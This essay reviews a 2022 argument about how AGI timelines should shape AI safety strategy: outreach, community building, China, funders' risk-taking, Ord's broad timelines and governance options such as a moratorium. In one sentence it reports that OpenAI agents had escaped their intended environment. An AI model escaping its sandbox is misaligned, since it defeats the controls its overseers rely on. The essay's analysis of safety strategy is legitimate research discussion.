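### Senior researchers and motivated young people

Campos was much more confident about targeted outreach (80%). On short timelines, he prioritized people who could contribute within a few years: senior researchers who work in top labs or have a high reputation in machine learning, and young people who already want to help and are willing to skip the standard curriculum. Talent matters too, but he thought motivation was the most important factor in whether someone starts contributing within a couple of years.

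Campos guessed that over the next five years, a senior researcher who starts to care about AI safety is worth at least ten junior ones, but he thought senior researchers were much harder to persuade. If the ratio is exactly ten, they are the better target only when the effort needed to persuade one would persuade fewer than ten juniors. The advice depends on that number of juniors, which Campos did not estimate.

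By September 2026, some very senior researchers were publicly expressing views that Campos had hoped they would adopt. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, left the company rather than contribute to a race that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running responsibly.

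These researchers agree more about the danger than about what to do. Hubinger supported Coxon's warning but believes that Anthropic is trying its best. Axios found executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint because they felt unable to slow down safely on their own. Campos called each persuaded researcher a huge win, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that concern inside a company can influence what it does, though it evidently doesn't let one company leave the race. These cases don't show that outreach works, since the researchers had plenty of alarming evidence, including OpenAI agents that had escaped their intended environment the month before.

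Concern can even lead people to build AGI. An article in Salon (2024) argues that people who warn of an AI apocalypse have accelerated AGI more than those who openly want to speed it up. Its first example is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century and invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* also describes the people most worried about safety as the ones now accelerating towards AGI. They may have been right to think that a careful developer was better than a careless one. Campos feared the same reasoning from governments, but he did not warn that researchers and funders, the people he most wanted to reach, could also adopt it.

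### Why students are worth more on long timelines

General community building has the joint highest figure in the table (90%). The simplest reason is that new people take time to start contributing. Suppose a student studies for five years before doing any useful safety work. The student then has two years to contribute if AGI arrives in seven years, and fifteen if it arrives in twenty. A more motivated person who starts after one year has six years in the first case and nineteen in the second. Starting early therefore triples the person's working time if AGI is seven years away, but adds only about a quarter if it is twenty years away.

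The other reason, Campos pointed out, is that good community builders bring in new community builders, who go on to form their own groups, so one person working today might be responsible for many new researchers in twenty years. For example, if each member of a group of ten brings in one person every five years, and each newcomer does the same, the group will have 20 members after five years and 160 after twenty. Campos also expected that having more PhD students would make AI safety a recognised academic subject, which would make later recruitment easier.

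A community can keep recruiting without doing much more research if there are too few jobs, or too few experienced people to supervise newcomers. One LessWrong commenter who was new to the field had found it very hard to get a stable full-time job in field-building, and thought it was "a bit crazy" that so little money was available if AI might kill everyone within twenty years.

AI progress may also have changed how valuable junior recruits are. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". If AI can do more of the work that new researchers usually start with, students who begin a long course now may find less to do when they finish, while people who can direct and check AI systems become more valuable. That would strengthen Campos's preference for senior researchers on short timelines. It would also weaken the case for students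 on long ones, unless their training teaches them to direct and check these systems.

Campos wanted community building to continue even if timelines were short. But he expected short timelines to hurt general recruitment into effective altruism more than outreach about AI safety, because people who join a broad movement still need time to turn to AI safety.

### China

Campos thought China was more likely to lead after 2030 than before, but he gave it a 35% chance of catching up by 2035, so he still expected it to be behind then. The LessWrong commenter who questioned his confidence also argued that the West had better universities and economic centres, and that open sharing of research helped every country at once. Campos replied that China had been better than the US at optimising almost everything, which he credited to centralisation and norms, including a lack of concern for human rights.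 This reason is very general and doesn't explain why China was behind in AI.

A 35% chance is still large enough to prepare for. Campos thought that Chinese developers cared little about safety and that the safety community had hardly any influence in China. He therefore recommended building bridges with Chinese researchers and developers on longer timelines (80%), after consulting people who know the country.

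Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans considered China more advanced in developing AI, while 12% chose the US and a third were not sure. Public opinion is weak evidence of which country is ahead. It is also unclear how hard the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI. Sceptics point to the lack of a central AGI project and to officials who talk mostly about industrial automation. Others point to the official meetings and investment that followed the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

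A short gap between the United States and China would make who leads less important than Campos suggested. If an American company builds AGI and a Chinese one follows half a year later, the Chinese company's safety practices still matter. Contacts with Chinese developers could then be valuable well before 2030. China's chance of leading is therefore a poor measure of the value of these contacts, though Campos's comparison may still hold because they take years to build.

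Safety work in China has grown since he wrote. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Chinese researchers still seem to study the dangers of superintelligence much less than Western researchers do, and the country has no free press or independent courts to hold developers to their promises.

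Campos warned against describing AI governance as "US vs China". He feared that Chinese developers would see safety as something domineering Americans were trying to impose on them, rather than as common sense. Bessent's argument for not pausing uses this framing. Sanders has tried the opposite approach. In an opinion piece in Kashmir Reader, he announced a discussion at the US Capitol between American and Chinese scientists about existential risk. The proposed ban on superintelligence would also direct the US to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Any such agreement would have to overcome suspicion in the US, where America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to one.

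## Planning for one arrival date or many

Campos's advice about companies, governments and recruits concerns where people should work. He also claimed that the best strategies have more variance on short timelines (75%), which affects how much risk people should take in that work. He considered this one of the most important effects of timelines on overall strategy, particularly for funders.

### Good founders now or better ones later

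Campos imagines a funder who is sure that a certain organisation should exist and knows two good but not ideal people who are ready to start it. The funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI will arrive after 2030, but if it will arrive sooner, those founders may start too late to matter. An organisation that wants a few more years of study before entering AI governance has the same problem. People with little time have to stop looking for better options sooner and accept a higher risk of a bad result and of missing the best choice.

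Some invented numbers show how the decision depends on the odds. Suppose funding the available founders now produces 6 units of good whenever AGI arrives. Waiting produces 10 units if AGI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. If *p* is the chance that it arrives early, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and funding now is better when

6 > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40%.

The funder can therefore think early AGI less likely than not and still be right to fund now. But weak founders can do lasting damage, for example by losing the trust of officials whom a better organisation would have needed. If that costs 3 units in the late case, funding now is worth only 3 there, and it is better when

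6*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 7/13, or about 54%.

Variance alone doesn't make a project more valuable in this calculation. If the new organisation had an even chance of producing 14 units or doing 2 units of harm, its average would still be 6 units and the threshold would still be 40%. Short timelines favour risky projects only because they make slow, careful alternatives worth less. A funder with a safe project that produces results quickly has no reason to prefer a risky one with the same average.

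Campos told a commenter that taking more variance was not good advice for everyone. He had included it because he thought people in AI governance were too risk-averse. He thought their caution helped in their daily work but made them pass over actions that would be much more useful on short timelines.

### The case for using the whole distribution

The day after Campos published, an EA Forum user called alexrjl objected to the idea of having "a timeline". People quote a median as shorthand for a spread of probabilities, then argue as if AGI would arrive on that date. But if the median moves by two years, the chance that AGI arrives by any given year changes by only a few percentage points.

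This is easy to check if the chance of AGI is the same every year. With a median of 10 years, the chance that it arrives within 7 years, or roughly between the post and 2030, is

1 − 0.5^(7/10) ≈ 38%.

With a median of 12 years, the probability is about 33%. The funder in the simpler version of the example should wait in both cases. A median of 9 years raises the probability to 42% and changes the decision, but the funder would lose very little by choosing wrongly, because funding now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5.8. Larger differences in the median matter much more. Waiting is worth only 3.8 to someone with a median of 5 years, and 7.8 to someone with a median of 20.

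These figures count against Campos's claim that a gap of more than a couple of years changes what people should do, but they leave his broader contrast between 5–10 and 15–20 years largely intact. They also depend on the assumption of a flat yearly chance of AGI arriving. A two-year shift would matter a great deal to someone confident that AGI would arrive within a particular two-year period, but alexrjl thought nobody should be that confident.

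Alexrjl was most worried about "plays for variance", which they thought tend to look good only to people who are extremely overconfident. For example, a funder whose median date for AGI is 7 years away, and who treats that date as fixed, would value funding the weak founders at 6 and waiting at 0. But the chance of early AGI is really 50%, so if weak founders can do damage, funding now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 5. In that case, the funder would make the wrong choice and think it was obviously right.

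Alexrjl went further and said that the gains if AGI comes quickly are not worth the expected harm if it doesn't. That is too general, because if a project would do no harm when AGI is late, the same funder should fund it now. Whether to fund a project now depends on how much harm it would do if AGI is late, and alexrjl gave some reasons to expect harm. One was the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people can each take a risky action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it.

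Campos agreed that funders and the movement as a whole should consider the full distribution of possible arrival dates. Although he had fairly short timelines, he wanted funders to hedge by supporting work that pays off later, such as AI safety in China. But he thought planning for every date was too demanding for individuals, and even for organisations, and that they should choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem. He still believed that funders were too cautious because they had carried over the habit of holding out for better founders, which is sensible in almost every other field.

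Campos's division of labour makes sense, since nobody can spend the same five years both on a doctorate and inside an AI company. But it only works if individuals plan for different arrival dates. If everyone's median estimate for AGI is 2032 and everyone plans for that year, the movement will be unprepared if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, so somebody has to notice which dates nobody is planning for.

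### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord took up the same problem in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in 2026. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed experts disagree so much and many are very uncertain themselves.

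Even people known for short timelines often spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

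Ord argues that a slow project can be worth choosing even if transformative AI might arrive before it has an effect. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview (Wiblin, 2026), reports Ord's view that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value. At 50%, the project would otherwise have to be twice as good as the alternative, so one with ten times the impact would still be the better choice.

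The discount covers only the chance of being too late. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that for some direct work this neglect matters more than the chance of missing the deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

One commenter on the EA Forum copy of the Forethought essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also expected work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI came late, and work aimed at a late date to be less useful if AI came early. This expectation seems right for, say, a method of monitoring AI agents, but it is much less convincing for a research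 field or a political career, which people cannot build quickly once they learn they have more time.

Campos and Ord wanted to correct opposite mistakes. In 2022, Campos thought people in AI governance were too slow and careful for a world in which AGI came before 2030. In 2026, Ord thought governments were still doing too little to prepare for early AI, but that professionals working on the problem might have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on AI arriving early. Each could have been right when he wrote. Ord was unsure about the professionals because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

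Ord's answer for individuals is close to Campos's. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks the community should cover every plausible period while each person specialises. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up. He also says specialists must not all bet on the same period, a condition missing from Campos's reply.

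The right date to plan for can also depend on the policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that security measures assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does more harm than building the means to test for it too early. Governments can wait to see what happens in the labour market before helping displaced workers, provided they have set up the programmes in advance. Like Brundage, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues favour investments useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government. But they warn that preparing too early also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that a premature rule prevented.

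### Where effort does the most good

How much effort an arrival date deserves depends on more than its likelihood, because the same work may achieve more if AGI arrives on one date than on another. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor call this difference leverage and try to estimate it in a Forethought note. They compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

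They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. People can reduce the risk that AI takes over, and the value of doing so is

reduction in risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Or they can make a future without a takeover better, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. The value of that is

improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover.

People who argue for focusing on short timelines usually mention only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future would go badly anyway. Each of them estimated how well it would go by assigning a probability to each of four conditions for a near-best future and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the conditions before it holding.

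| Condition | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
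| People reflect well on their values and can compromise with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Reported value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both found the future most valuable in the 2035 scenario. If AI research is automated by 2027, progress is likely to be sudden and a small group has a better chance of seizing power. By 2045, China is more likely to lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the value for 2035 is still the highest.

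Taylor's ratio between 2035 and 2027 is 1.29, and MacAskill's is 1.54. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's (the 29% and 54% thresholds). This assumes the scenarios are equally likely. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need a cut of more than about 2.6 points on Taylor's figures, or 3.1 on MacAskill's.

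MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once plausibly pass the test, and should focus on shorter timelines. Funders probably don't pass, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two when the main shortage is of skilled people. By 2035, funders could have supported new organisations and might be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans can control. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve a future without a takeover focus on longer timelines, such as 2045, because a takeover is then less likely by default.

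Campos thought the case for accepting variance applied especially to funders, but MacAskill and Taylor advise funders to look further ahead. A funder who follows their advice has more reason to wait for better founders, which weakens Campos's example. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the good-enough founders are themselves scarce and can start immediately, since skilled people are in short supply when timelines are short.

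The estimates are too rough to rely on heavily. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and they initially expected the future to be most valuable on longer timelines. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 highest. They calculated only the value of the future in each scenario, leaving the other half of the comparison, how much risk anyone can remove, to judgement. They consider the method more important than the numbers. It offers a way to express how much better a strategy does on one timeline than on another, which Campos's percentages left out.

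Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* reaches a slightly different balance without calculating anything. Delaney's first reason to favour short timelines is that if AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have had the chance to help, so each matters more. The near future is also easier to predict, and switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, except for work such as movement building that cannot be rushed. Delaney's reasons to favour long timelines are that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later, that some work has to happen in sequence, and that a later American administration may be more willing to regulate AI.

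Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median of 10 years, that date is about 5 years away. Like Ord, Delaney wants people to specialise, with those already in AI companies or key government posts focusing on very short timelines and school students on longer ones.

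Two of Delaney's considerations favor planning for different arrival dates, depending on how likely an AI disaster is. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually fast scenarios, so help is needed there. If disaster is very likely, the scenarios in which people survive are probably slow ones, and work on those has a better chance of making the difference. Two people who agree on a timeline forecast can therefore have good reasons to plan for different dates if they disagree about how likely disaster is.

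### Large-scale coordination and a moratorium

Campos warned people to beware of large-scale coordination on short timelines (80%), mostly because efforts that involve many parties usually take years to have any effect. He wrote that anyone whose plan for a pre-2030 world depended on such an effort should probably begin carrying it out within the next few years, and so should start building the coalitions at once. He added that it might be better to work with organisations that move faster.

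SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, start from what would make the world safe. They add a second variable to timelines, which is how hard it is to align AI. At the easy end of their scale, existing training methods are enough. At the hard end, alignment needs fundamentally new methods or is impossible. They then compare three strategies:

- **Cooperative development:** national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that they can build defences before dangerous AI spreads.
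- **Strategic advantage:** the US or a group of allies takes control of AI development and races to build aligned AI first.
- **Global moratorium:** countries jointly slow or stop the development of AI above a certain level of capability.

Cooperative development works best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Strategic advantage becomes a stronger option when timelines are under about five years and alignment is not too hard. If alignment is very hard, SammyDMartin and colleagues favour a moratorium unless timelines are long, because nobody could control the AI, whoever built it first. On extremely short timelines, they find a moratorium more necessary even when alignment is easier, since society would have no time to prepare for misuse or for conflict between states.

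They find a large agreement most necessary in exactly the case where Campos was wary of one, but he was asking what people could arrange in time. They assume that all three strategies are possible in principle and that the reader has no initial preference among them, and they separately rank the moratorium as the hardest to bring about. Short timelines can make an agreement both more valuable and less likely. Suppose a moratorium would be worth 100 units on short timelines and 40 on long ones, but the chance of getting it is 2% in the first case and 10% in the second. Working for it then has an expected value of 2 units on short timelines and 4 on long ones.

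A failed attempt can also do harm by slowing only the most careful developers and helping the others catch up, which SammyDMartin and colleagues think could be worse than never having tried. Campos's preference for faster-moving organisations is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks an agreement has a tiny chance of success. But it is a poor guide if alignment is thought to be nearly impossible, because persuading one company to be careful would then achieve little unless the others stopped as well.

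The chance of an agreement depends on more than when AGI arrives. SammyDMartin and colleagues suggest that countries could agree in advance on a moratorium that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability, so that the slow negotiations would happen before the emergency. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord expects more capable systems to make the danger visible to leaders who now regard it as speculative. He thinks the US and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that people give up on the problem of verification after very little thought. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union wanted to prove that they had destroyed bombers, and they found that they could do so by sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes would see them. Ord suggests that the US and China could destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

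That idea came after people had worked on the problem for a long time, which supports Campos's advice to start early. He gave that advice four years ago, and the period in which he thought such plans should start has largely passed. Anyone who expects AGI before 2030 now has to rely on existing coalitions, or on an agreement among few enough countries to reach it quickly.
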